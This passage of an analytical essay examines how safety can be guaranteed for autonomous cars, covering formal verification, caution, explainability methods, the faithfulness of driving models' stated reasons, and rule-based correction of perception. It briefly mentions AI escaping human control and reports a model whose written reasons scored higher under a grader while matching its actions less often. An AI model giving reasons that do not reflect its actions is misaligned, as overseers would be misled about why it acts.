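The best reply to the claim that nobody can list a city's situations comes, oddly enough, from Sifakis. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, don't try to list scenes. They sort them by where vehicles' paths can conflict, and need only three types:

- *Road:* there is no junction in view, and the car follows whatever is nearest ahead.
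- *Merging:* the car's route joins a lane whose traffic has priority. Overtaking counts as two merges with some straight driving in between.
- *Crossing:* the route goes through a junction with lights, a stop sign or a yield sign.

In each type, the car has a *free space*, which is the stretch of its route up to the nearest obstacle or the sign it must respect, or shorter if the speed limits require it. The basic rule is that the car must always be able to stop inside its free space.

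A car approaching a yield sign first drives cautiously enough to stop at the sign. It may go on only when

V·t + B(V) ≤ d

where V is the speed limit on the priority road, t the time the car needs to get through the conflict area, B(V) the distance in which a vehicle can brake from speed V, and d the distance of the nearest arriving vehicle from that area. Take a limit of 50 km/h, a crossing time of 4 seconds and braking at 3.4 m/s². An arriving vehicle could cover 56 metres in that time and would need another 28 to stop, so the car may go if the vehicle is at least 84 metres away.

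If the car detects no vehicle on the priority road, it assumes that one is just beyond its view and approaching at the speed limit. This assumption substitutes for one piece of common sense, since it makes the car behave as if hidden vehicles existed without any general knowledge of hidden things.

The proof works step by step. If every vehicle can stop inside its free space and satisfies the condition for its type of configuration, no two free spaces overlap. All of this remains true after every vehicle takes its next small step according to the rules. A system that starts safe therefore stays collision-free for any number of vehicles on any map that meets the assumptions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) describes using a similar reduction in testing to pick out a few critical configurations with a minimal number of vehicles, instead of analysing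 long drives.

The assumptions are where the city comes back in:

| What the proof assumes | What could violate it |
|---|---|
| Perception supplies a correct map of roads, signals and obstacles, with positions and speeds | Cones that close a lane, if the car misreads them |
| Everyone obeys the traffic rules | A driver who runs a red light |
| Obstacles are vehicles or signals | A pedestrian, a llama or deep water |
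| The car's view ahead and to the side never shrinks | A van that pulls up and blocks the view |
| Stretches of plain road separate junctions and merges | Two junctions a few metres apart |
| The car knows its braking distance | Ice |

Bozga and Sifakis had not yet tested the method in a simulator, and it doesn't yet cover parking or U-turns. Engineers could relax some of the assumptions, for example by treating a pedestrian as another kind of obstacle and assuming the worst about where she will walk.

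The assumption about perception is much harder to relax. The method leaves it to the perception module to decide that the water across the road is not free space, that the stacked cones on the verge do not mark a closure, and that the officer's raised hand has just changed who has priority. The premise about unlisted situations is therefore about half right, because the ways vehicles can collide fit into a short list but the things a scene can mean do not.

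Still, this division of labour is useful. In what Sifakis and Harel call "relative verification", engineers prove the conventional parts of the system correct, assuming that the AI parts are correct too. If perception is good enough throughout all but one in 100,000 trips, and the other assumptions hold, at most one trip in 100,000 can end in a collision. Sifakis and Harel concede that someone would first have to define what it means for the AI parts to be correct, so the specification gap remains.

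### When caution is enough

The simplest reply to the claim that only general knowledge can produce the right response to an unlisted situation is that a car can stop for something without identifying it. This is a good reply for slow streets. Where the limit is 30 km/h, stopping is a decent response to a llama, a parade or a child in a carnival costume.

But stopping causes problems too, and they add up. In the earlier long-tail example, a car met a new kind of scene about every 83 minutes. If cars stopped each time, a fleet of 1,000 would make more than 700 stops an hour.

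Caution can also leave a car stuck. Suppose parked vans limit its view of the priority road in the example above to 60 metres. The rule requires 84, so the car must assume a vehicle is coming just out of view and keeps waiting, even if the road is empty. A human driver would edge forward to see more. Bozga and Sifakis acknowledge that extreme caution can cause deadlocks, and Sifakis and Harel describe the simplest one, four cars at a four-way stop all waiting for one another. According to Sifakis, a fleet of driverless cars once blocked an intersection for hours because each followed its own logic and no single car could clear the jam.

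On fast roads, stopping may be the dangerous choice. A car that stops in a freeway lane because it can't interpret some cones may be hit from behind, while one that drives on may hit a worker. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco shows that pulling over can be worse than staying put. The cautious response depends on the situation, so a cautious default still requires some judgement.

Engineers can make much of that judgement in advance by keeping cars off roads where stopping is dangerous. Sifakis and Harel agree that confining a car to a restricted area makes perception far easier. But choosing the area well takes some luck or experience. In 2022 they thought convoys of automated trucks on highways seemed feasible in the near future, but in 2026 Waymo had its most persistent trouble on freeways.

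A default also works only if the car detects that it hasn't understood the scene. The Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses acted on a wrong interpretation without detecting the error.

When a car notices a problem, it can ask a person for help. Latapie sees this reliance on remote staff as a sign that the cars lack common sense. But for a guarantee of the whole service, it doesn't matter whether the common sense comes from the car or the staff, as long as the answer arrives in time. It won't arrive in time when a child runs into the road, but that case mostly calls for low speed and quick braking, which don't depend on a deep understanding of children.

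The premise still holds, but in fewer cases than its supporters suggest. A car seems to need general knowledge when it has no time to ask for help, when stopping is risky, and when a scene looks familiar but means something different from usual.

### The march of nines

If rules and caution can cover so much, patient engineering might cover the rest. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer vision team until 2022, called this a "march of nines" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine. Each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work as the first. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

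On this scale, 90% is one nine and 99% is two. Measured by the share of miles without an injury crash, human drivers are at about 5.4 nines and Waymo is at about 6.2, an advantage of less than one nine. Sifakis's limit would be about 9.4 nines at 25 mph.

If each further nine of reliability takes the same work, as Karpathy suggests, failures should keep falling by a steady factor as developers carry on. If an ability is missing, progress should level off at a ceiling, as Latapie expects. Waymo's record is mixed, because its injury rate is low but its cars have repeatedly entered construction zones after each repair. A long tail of the troublesome kind makes constant effort per nine look optimistic, since each further nine would take far more driving than the last. Developers could keep the effort constant only by finding repairs that fix whole families of situations at once, including ones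 they haven't seen, and common sense would be such a repair if a machine had it.

Some companies hope to get common sense from larger models. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems that they say are capable of humanlike reasoning. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in 2026 that Waymo had tried such tools, but that purely end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at Waymo's scale. He said that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, still hallucinate, and a car can't start over when that happens. He also argued that better AI can't make up for a lack of sensors or detailed maps.

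Both sides have a commercial interest in the argument. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt favour a company that has done years of testing, and Waymo's rivals would gain a great deal if a clever model could replace that testing. Waymo's claim would be easier to assess if the company gave failure rates for the systems it tried. Taken at face value, the claim is that a large model is not enough for safety. Waymo doesn't say that cars can do without broad knowledge, and it has moved from many specialised models to fewer, larger ones.

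### Whether broader intelligence is harder to guarantee

Giving a car common sense, for instance by adding a large vision-language model, might help it cope with more situations but also make its safety harder to guarantee. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. A car that uses narrow AI on known streets can at least have statistical guarantees.

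*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats narrowness as a safety measure in its own right. It gives the example of a future car that drives better than any human and is highly autonomous, but poses a negligible risk of escaping human control because it can do little else. Loss of control is a different danger from running someone over, but it does give developers a reason to add no more generality than driving needs.

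A mathematical result seems at first to settle the matter. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. Everything depends on the definitions:

- An *accurate* system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
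- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts ideas of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. In its simplest form, it concerns a system A that reads a program, assesses whether the program will eventually stop, and always answers in finite time. A second program, G, runs A on G's own code. G runs forever if A answers "it stops", and stops at once if A gives any other answer. Both "it stops" and "it never stops" would therefore be false, so an accurate A has to answer "don't know", which makes G stop. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A can't give that answer, so A lacks human-level reasoning.

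Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through networks that a program describes. They also relax the accuracy requirement, so that the system's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. Even then, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99%, but the system always declines to answer about it.

None of this limits how safely a car can drive. Under the theorem, a system can be accurate and trusted as long as people can solve some problem that it can't. The problems in the proofs are puzzles about the system itself, and a taxi doesn't need to solve them to drive well. Accuracy in this sense is also a much stricter standard than drivers are held to, since a single wrong answer violates it, while a safety case has to show only that the risk is reasonable. The proofs also deal with programs, which are exact, not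 with camera images. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser versions of the three properties may well be compatible. The result is a reason not to promise a machine that is never wrong and can do whatever people can, but a car doesn't have to be such a machine to recognise a parade.

The more practical difficulty is how to check common sense. Sifakis distinguishes systems whose results can be checked with a formula from systems whose results a person has to interpret. A driving system belongs to the first group if we consider only its movements, because a computer can check whether two vehicles touched. A language model belongs to the second group, because no formula can confirm an output such as "the officer wants us to wait" from the car's model.

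Developers could ignore the report and judge only the driving, but they would again be relying on crash counts. Common sense can justify confidence before a rare event happens only if someone finds out what knowledge the car's system contains.

Sifakis shows with two formulas why behaviour alone won't reveal it. Let does(x, a) mean that car x performs action a, may(x, a) that the rules stored in the car permit it, and knows(x, p) that the car's stored knowledge includes p. A car that runs a red light may be in either of two states:

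does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a))

does(x, a) ∧ ¬knows(x, ¬may(x, a))

In the first case, the car's software contains the rule against the action but gives priority to something else. In the second, the rule is missing. A bystander couldn't tell the two apart, but engineers would have to change the car's priorities to fix the first and add the rule to fix the second. The Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on seem closer to the first case, though only an inspection of the software could confirm it.

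According to Sifakis, current AI systems generally don't hold their knowledge in a form that anyone can inspect. He proposes an architecture that keeps goals, rules and facts about the world in an explicit store. He accepts that even if engineers can read a rule in that store, the rule may be wrong or the car may override it.

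## Explainable AI as evidence for safety

Explainable AI tries to show which features, concepts or reasons led a model to its output, which behaviour alone can't reveal. A safety case could use such explanations before release to find accidental cues the model relies on, or to check that a pedestrian detector uses faces and limbs. After a crash, investigators could use them to trace the cause.

Investigators already use something similar to explainable AI. They could reconstruct how Uber's software had classified Elaine Herzberg because the software's modules passed classifications and forecasts to one another. A single network that turns camera images directly into a path leaves no such record.

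Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, sets three conditions for any method that supplies evidence to a safety case: it must measure what the claim requires, people must know that it works, and engineers must apply it correctly. Many explanations fail the second condition.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours each pixel of an image by its importance to the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

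Sᵢ = |∂z / ∂xᵢ|

where z is the network's raw value for, say, "pedestrian" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. A high Sᵢ means that a slight change to that pixel would change z a lot.

Heatmaps have exposed real defects. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. The heatmaps highlighted a source tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs, which suggested that the classifier was relying on the tag. The researchers confirmed this by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled a horse.

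A gradient can also miss what matters. Suppose a network computes

z = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

where x₁ is 1 if a head is visible and x₂ is 1 if legs are visible. With both visible, z is 1, and a slight change to either input makes no difference. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the heatmap marks neither the head nor the legs, although z would drop to 0 without them.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, barely changed when the later layers became random. They still showed a crisp outline of the object, which could reassure a reviewer even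 though it came mostly from edges in the photograph.

Later work found weaknesses in the test. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some failures came from the choice of tasks. If every picture has one object on a plain background, a random network may respond to the object too. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that strong signals from the early layers can survive when later layers are randomised, so even a good heatmap may not change completely. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed, and passing it shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights.

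Two other results are more serious for safety cases. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted cues and tested whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations mostly failed to do so, especially when the cue was something like a blurred background. Some heatmaps also pointed to cues that the network didn't use. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that several popular methods can do no better than guessing at questions such as whether changing a feature would change the output. An engineer who wants to know whether a detector needs the patrol car should paint it out of the image and run the detector again.

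### Concept analysis

Heatmaps show where a network is sensitive, but don't put a name to what it has found there. Concept analysis starts from a named concept and looks for it inside the network. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, describe the usual procedure, which for the concept "eye" goes as follows:

1. Collect images that contain eyes and mark where the eyes are.
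2. Run the images through the trained network and record the output of one layer. At each position p on a coarse grid, this output is a list of numbers, a(p).
3. Train a linear probe, s(p) = σ(w·a(p) + b), to score whether position p shows an eye. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the network unchanged.
4. Measure on new images how well the probe's output matches the marked eyes.

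The probe has to be simple. The photograph itself contains enough information to find the eyes, so a powerful probe could find them even if the network had done nothing to find them. A linear probe can succeed only if the network has already done most of the processing needed.

Engineers can then test rules about things that are not in the network's output. Schwalbe (2022) gives the example "eyes usually belong to an obstacle" in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods*. An ordinary detector outputs boxes for people and cars but none for eyes, so engineers cannot check the rule from its output alone.

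Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, tested a similar rule, "heads and limbs belong to a person", on two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. They trained probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. In one version of the test, the degree to which a pixel satisfies the rule is

F = 1 − a + a·b

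where a is the score for a body part and b the detector's score for a person at the same place. If a probe finds an eye with a score of 0.9 but the detector gives "person" only 0.2, F is 0.28, and the low value raises an alarm. The detector has probably missed someone whose eye it had partly recognised.

The probes located body parts only roughly. At the best threshold, the overlap between the marked body parts and the probe's output ranged from 14% for ankles in EfficientDet to 44% for eyes in Mask R-CNN. The alarm score was higher for an image in which the detector had missed a sizeable part of a person than for one in which it hadn't about 70% of the time for EfficientDet and 63% for Mask R-CNN, compared with 50% for guessing. With a strict threshold for EfficientDet, at least 95% of alarms were correct, but they flagged only about a tenth of the faulty images. With a lax threshold, alarms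 flagged 98% of the faulty images, but up to 40% of alarms were false.

The method was more useful for finding patterns. The researchers looked at the images that broke the rule most clearly and found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Mask R-CNN confused features of people with those of animals and puppets, and drew boxes that were too small around people partly hidden by objects. Developers can use findings like these to choose new training images.

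A high score on the rule is much less informative, because the rule holds automatically where a is 0. Both detectors scored above 0.97 out of 1 for consistency over the test images, but most pixels in those images show no body part. A network that fails to register a child at all also satisfies the rule perfectly.

Probes can also learn accidental cues. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues tested probes for more than 50 concepts in seven networks by pasting objects cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The probes often did worse on unfamiliar backgrounds, including roads. A probe for "animal" trained mostly on photographs of fields may therefore seem reliable but fail on animals on the road. If training the probe on varied backgrounds fixes the problem, the fault was in the probe's examples. Otherwise, the network itself may represent the animal differently on a road.

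Even an accurate probe shows only that the network contains information about eyes, which the detector may never use. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues proposed checking this by measuring how the output changes when the layer's numbers move slightly in the direction w. If the score for "person" doesn't change, the network probably isn't using the concept in that image, at least as the probe represents it.

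### The written reasons of driving models

Some recent driving models write their own explanations. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes camera images, writes a short account of what the car should do and why, and then produces a path for about the next six seconds. For example, it might write that the car should move left because a stopped truck blocks the right side of the lane. Such an account looks like the evidence of common sense that a safety case needs, and an investigator could read it after a crash.

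A model's written reason for its driving path would be good evidence of safety only if it had helped to produce that path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls such reasoning *faithful* and distinguishes it from reasoning that merely improves the driving. The paper proves that, under its definition, a faithful model's reasons must be consistent with the scene, with one another and with the path. But consistent reasons don't prove that a model is faithful, since it could compute the path separately and still write reasons that fit it.

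NVIDIA's training results show that even consistency between a model's text and its path has to be trained. Its engineers rewarded a small version of the model for reasoning that another AI model graded highly. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, so someone who read only the text would have thought the model had improved, but the share of cases in which text and path matched fell from 62% to 53%. Once the engineers also rewarded matches, the share rose to 85%.

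Researchers can test whether the text causes the path by changing only the text. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, did this with a model they had trained. When they replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100. In another test, they reversed the sideways part of the car's recent movement in the written input. In every case they inspected, the model gave correct reasons for turning one way and then planned a path the other way.

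A model trained without images or reasoning scored 92.92, slightly more than the full model. It had learned to continue the car's current movement, which was enough to do well on this benchmark. The result therefore reflects the benchmark as much as the value of written reasoning, since a model has little need for images or reasoning when it can score well without them.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran a broader test on four published models. They deleted the reasoning or rewrote its decision, and measured how far the path moved on average. From this they subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase, which is why one figure is slightly negative. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras. The last column covers unedited scenes in which the text announced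 a move to the left or right:

| Model and dataset | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
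| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, but changing the decision in the text affects the path less than deleting the text does. Both the text and the path may follow the navigation instruction that the model receives, in which case the reasons given in the text would have little influence on the action.

Alpamayo-1.5 has the opposite problem. Rewriting its decision moves the path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras does, so the content of the text has some influence. But the path ended on the stated side in only 46% of cases, no better than chance. This figure may understate how often the path matches the decision, because a car that moves right to pass a truck could be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path, and a bend in the road could carry it to the other side. NVIDIA's 85% isn't directly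 comparable, since it comes from a different version of the model and a score that also covers speed and driving straight ahead.

The experiment measured how far the path moved, which is less informative than measuring whether it moved as the new text required. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies this stricter criterion to language models. Each change has a known target answer, and the test checks whether the model switches to it. To meet the same criterion, a car would have to produce a path to the right when "left" is rewritten as "right".

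Manalu and colleagues also painted out the object named in a model's written reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text no longer mentioned the object, so the written reasons do depend on the images. But the new path did not always match the action described in the new text.

A third study gives weaker evidence. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found practically no correlation (−0.1) between how well 13 models answered questions about causes in traffic and how accurately they predicted the car's path, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The team also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory versions and saw no change in the path, but tested only one scene. The larger experiment by Manalu and colleagues suggests that the reasoning text does influence that model somewhat.

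Training may strengthen the connection. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to detect inconsistencies between the scene, the reasons and the path, then used its output as a reward in training the driving model. The driving model then responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading existing model to rare events edited into images. This is better evidence than a higher consistency score because it comes from changing the scene and observing how the path responds.

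Until tests like these show a strong connection between the written reasons and the driving of the model in a given car, investigators should treat each reason as a lead to follow up. If the reason given for slowing is a pedestrian, they can remove the pedestrian from the recording and check whether the car still slows.

### From finding defects to ruling them out

Engineers can prove that a classifier relies on a source tag by editing one photograph, but no number of sensible heatmaps can rule out a similar flaw in a detector, because the next image may contain a cue that nobody thought to look for. Concept analysis has the same limit, since engineers can probe only for concepts they have named.

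The zero-failure bound applies here too. Suppose a reviewer examines explanations of 500 random detections and finds no accidental cue. Even if the method and the reviewer never miss one, up to 0.6% of detections could depend on such a cue, at 95% confidence. If together they catch only half of these cues, the bound rises to 1.2%. Explanations are therefore far more useful for deciding where to test than for replacing tests.

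Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm that a network's weights carry out, have a good answer to this. If engineers understood the whole algorithm, they could prove things about its behavior on every input, whereas a reviewer who looks at images one at a time sees only a sample. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues did this for small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. They used their understanding of the weights to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs, with much less computation than checking every input would take. The better they understood a network, the tighter the bound. But small parts of the computation that they couldn't explain added up and weakened the proofs, which would be a much bigger problem in a network with hundreds of millions of weights.

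Their task also had an exact specification, because everyone agrees on which number is largest. Even a complete understanding of how a pedestrian detector works would not provide an exact specification of what it should detect.

A more modest use of explainable AI seems feasible, because knowing how a network works could help justify a statistical guarantee's assumption that future streets resemble the test streets. Suppose engineers paint the patrol cars out of photographs of police officers, then restore only the internal signals that they believe represent a patrol car. If neither step changes the score for "officer", the network probably doesn't rely on patrol cars. Its record in a city where officers arrive by car would then be better evidence of how it will perform in a city where they arrive on foot. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the result of such experiments as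 an average over a stated population of interventions, so a claim about how the network works can have its own statistical guarantee, though only for the kinds of intervention in that population.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of research as still at an early stage in robotics. Developers who need a dependable explanation sooner can give the planner only the stated description of the scene, not the raw images. The description then has to influence the path, because the planner has no other information about the street. The classical design with its list of boxes already works this way. However, the planner can't respond to anything the description leaves out, as when the Cruise taxi's software reported nobody under the car.

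## Hybrid AI that corrects perception with rules and logic

Hybrid AI combines a neural network with explicit rules. A program can sometimes use these rules to infer that someone is missing from a scene description, based on the rest of it. For example, if the perception network detected a cyclist beside a turning car a moment ago and detects none now, the cyclist is probably behind the car.

Most hybrid perception systems work the same way. A neural network detects objects, and software turns them into symbols, short statements such as "object 7 is a cyclist" or "object 7 is on the road". The system then applies rules to derive what else must be true and what can't be. If these conclusions conflict with the network's output, the system revises the output.

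Rules about symbols are attractive for safety guarantees because they avoid part of the specification gap. Engineers can read and test an exact statement such as "an object that passes behind another object still exists", and prove what follows from it. Whether such rules make a car safer depends on how accurately the symbols represent what is on the street.

### Explaining why a cyclist disappeared

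*Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) starts from a familiar danger, in which a car ahead signals a right turn while a cyclist rides in front of it and to its right. As the car turns, it hides the cyclist, who then reappears. An ordinary detector reports no cyclist in the frames where the cyclist is hidden.

Their program looks for the best explanation of the disappearance. Logicians call this kind of reasoning *abduction*, and doctors use it when they go from symptoms to a diagnosis. The program repeats the following steps for every video frame:

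1. A neural network draws boxes around the objects it detects. For each object the program is already tracking, a motion filter predicts where the box should be now.
2. The program measures how well each predicted box fits each detected box, by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover.
3. It considers the possible ways to match them. It can give a track a new detection, or it can end, pause, resume or ignore the track. A detection can continue a track, start a new one or count as noise.
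4. It needs a reason for each pause. Either the network missed the object, or the object is hiding behind another one, which the rules allow only if their predicted boxes overlap.
5. Among the explanations that satisfy the rules, it picks the one with the best overall fit and then the lowest cost. Ending a track costs 5 points and so does starting one, which discourages the program from concluding that one cyclist has vanished and a different one has appeared.

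The cyclist's predicted box overlaps the car's and no detection matches it, so one rule lets the program pause the track and record that the cyclist is hidden behind the car. A second rule extends her earlier movement to predict when and where she will reappear, and a third triggers a warning if that place is in front of the vehicle.

The paper illustrates its code with hidden cars. In one video, a car disappears behind another at frame 179, and the program predicts that it will reappear at frame 202, 107 pixels further right and 24 pixels lower in the image. The rules are short enough for a reader to find mistakes in them, which nobody could do by reading the weights of a network. For example, the printed rule for this prediction uses the sideways speed for both the sideways and the downward movement. This is probably a misprint, because the program's prediction moves the car much further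 sideways than down.

Suchan and colleagues tested the program on KITTI, a public set of recordings from a car, and on two sets of videos of busy public places called MOT 2017 and MOT 2020. The accuracy score below is 1 minus the number of errors divided by the number of labelled positions. An identity switch is an error in which the program confuses one object with another or gives it a new identity. Each cell compares simple tracking with abduction:

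| Dataset | Accuracy | Misses | Phantoms | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | 45.7% → 50.5% | 11,182 → 10,439 | 785 → 1,311 | 1,097 → 165 |
| KITTI, pedestrians | 28.7% → 32.6% | 6,119 → 5,477 | 1,261 → 1,899 | 539 → 115 |
| MOT 2017 | 41.4% → 46.2% | 60,164 → 54,421 | 4,877 → 5,195 | 779 → 800 |
| MOT 2020 | 49.5% → 50.7% | 531,529 → 537,427 | 5,271 → 4,120 | 36,560 → 17,658 |

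On KITTI, abduction was much better at keeping track of which object was which. This matters because a car needs an object's history to forecast its path. Abduction helped less with detecting whether anyone was there. For pedestrians, it removed 642 misses but added 638 false detections, so nearly all of the net gain came from fewer identity switches. The researchers were not trying to build the best possible tracker, and they matched objects only by the overlap of their boxes.

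The reasoning was fast enough for ordinary scenes, at about 34 frames per second on KITTI. In artificial scenes, the rate fell from 32 frames per second with 10 objects to 16 with 20 and 2 with 50. With 100 objects, which a crowded junction could well contain, each frame took 4 seconds.

Abduction also works only for objects the car has already detected. If a child has been standing behind a parked van since before the car arrived, the program has no lost track to explain. Its rules can also do harm, such as the one that lets a detection continue a track only if both are of the same type. Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road in Tempe, so a strict version of this rule would have broken her track repeatedly. A looser rule that treated "bicycle" and "other" as compatible could have preserved it.

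### Inferring a red light from other drivers

A driver who can't make out a traffic light in the glare can look at what other drivers are doing. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this habit into rules. Under these rules, the car's light is red if a group of vehicles is driving across the junction in front of the car, or if the vehicle ahead has stopped at the light. If a group of vehicles changes lanes at the same place and there is no junction to explain it, something is blocking the lane.

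A "group" means at least two vehicles that do the same thing in nearly the same place within 20 seconds. Networks supply the positions and manoeuvres of the other vehicles. If the rules and the network give different results for the light, the system uses the result from the rules.

The researchers tested the system on eight recordings from CARLA, an open driving simulator, with 100 or 200 other vehicles and some bad weather. The rules raised accuracy on red lights in all eight, by between 5 and 56 percentage points. In one recording it rose from 48% to 95%. (The 2026 paper prints 85%, but Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, gives 95% for the same test, and only that figure fits the other scores.)

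These gains look less impressive given that the original network detected only 5% to 41% of the red lights. The published scores imply that the light was red in about 78% of frames in one recording, so a program that always answered "red" would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the hybrid system. It would also have beaten the hybrid system in two other recordings. Such a program would be useless in a car, but the comparison shows that the original network was a weak baseline.

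Rules like these could reduce accuracy if the network is already good. Kimbrell and colleagues put the accuracy of the rules at around 95%, and as low as 70% in some tests. If the rules are right in 95% of the frames where they apply and the network is right in 99.9%, then in 1,000 such frames the rules are wrong in 50 and the network in one. A system that always follows the rules would therefore make far more mistakes in those frames than the network alone.

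The obvious remedy is to apply the rules only when the network's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In a second test, the researchers did this after adding noise to the light detection, and accuracy rose from 61–79% to 83–96%. This design is more sensible, but it relies on the network being unsure when it is wrong, and networks are often confident in their mistakes.

The obstacle tests are harder to interpret. The hybrid system scored 100% in all four, but every frame contained an obstruction and the other cars always swerved around it, so a program that reported an obstacle in every frame would also have scored 100%. When the obstacles were animals that the network had never seen, the system recognised them in 29% of the relevant frames in one town and 33% in the other, which would fit two frames out of seven and two out of six. These tests are far too weak to support the conclusion by Kimbrell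 and colleagues that they have proved 100% accurate perception to be possible.

The rules also assume that other drivers know something the car doesn't. Two drivers who run a red light together would still count as a group. If both vehicles belong to the same driverless fleet as the car, they may have misread the scene the same way, and the car would treat their mistake as evidence.

### Soft rules for things that are usually true

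Much of what people know about streets is true most of the time. A strict logical rule has no room for "usually", so some researchers use soft logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. If a is the truth value of a rule's condition and b that of its conclusion, the rule "a implies b" has the penalty

max(0, a − b)

There is no penalty as long as the conclusion is at least as true as the condition.

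*Plants Don't Walk on the Street* (Adilova, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to camera images. The title suggests the rule that if something is walking on the street, it is not a plant. Suppose the network mistakes a man in a green coat for a bush. The system gives a value of 0.9 to "this object is walking on the street" but only 0.2 to "this object is not a plant", so the penalty is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

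The system can now look for a value of b that reduces the penalty without departing too far from the network's answer. If it squares both quantities and gives them equal weight, it minimises

(b − 0.2)² + (0.9 − b)²

The result is b = 0.55, so the object is now slightly more likely not to be a plant. If the rule counts three times as much as the network, b rises to about 0.73.

Adilova and colleagues wrote about 20 rules and learned their weights from labelled images. The rule that an object with a pavement under it is a pedestrian received a weight of 0.96. The rule that an object near a traffic sign is a pedestrian received almost no weight, so the researchers discarded it. Learning the weights therefore also shows which supposedly common-sense rules are false.

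It can also give weight to a rule for the wrong reason. The rule "If there is road under an object, it is a pedestrian" received a weight of 0.77, which makes sense only because the study had three classes: pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic signals. On a real street, the rule would classify every car as a pedestrian.

The team then added artificial brightness, fog, frost and snow to the images. The network's scores dropped sharply while those of the rules barely changed, and a combination of the two did better than the network alone. But the outlines of the objects came from human labels, which the artificial weather didn't affect. As the Lamarr Institute's *Plants don’t walk on the street* acknowledges, a real system would have to get these outlines from sources that are not fully reliable. The test set also contained only about 20 pedestrians, compared with 2,000 traffic signs. Some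 of the rules' apparent robustness was accidental, because snow and brightness made the images whiter, and white was one of the colours the rules used to recognise a sign.

During training, developers can also add such penalties to the usual penalty for wrong labels. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) reports improvements of up to 3.95% in a standard detection score when only 20% of the data had labels. This training helps performance more than it helps a guarantee, because the network will break the rule less often but may still break it on a new image. A program that applies a strict rule to the network's output can enforce it every time.

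### Using knowledge to decide when to doubt the network

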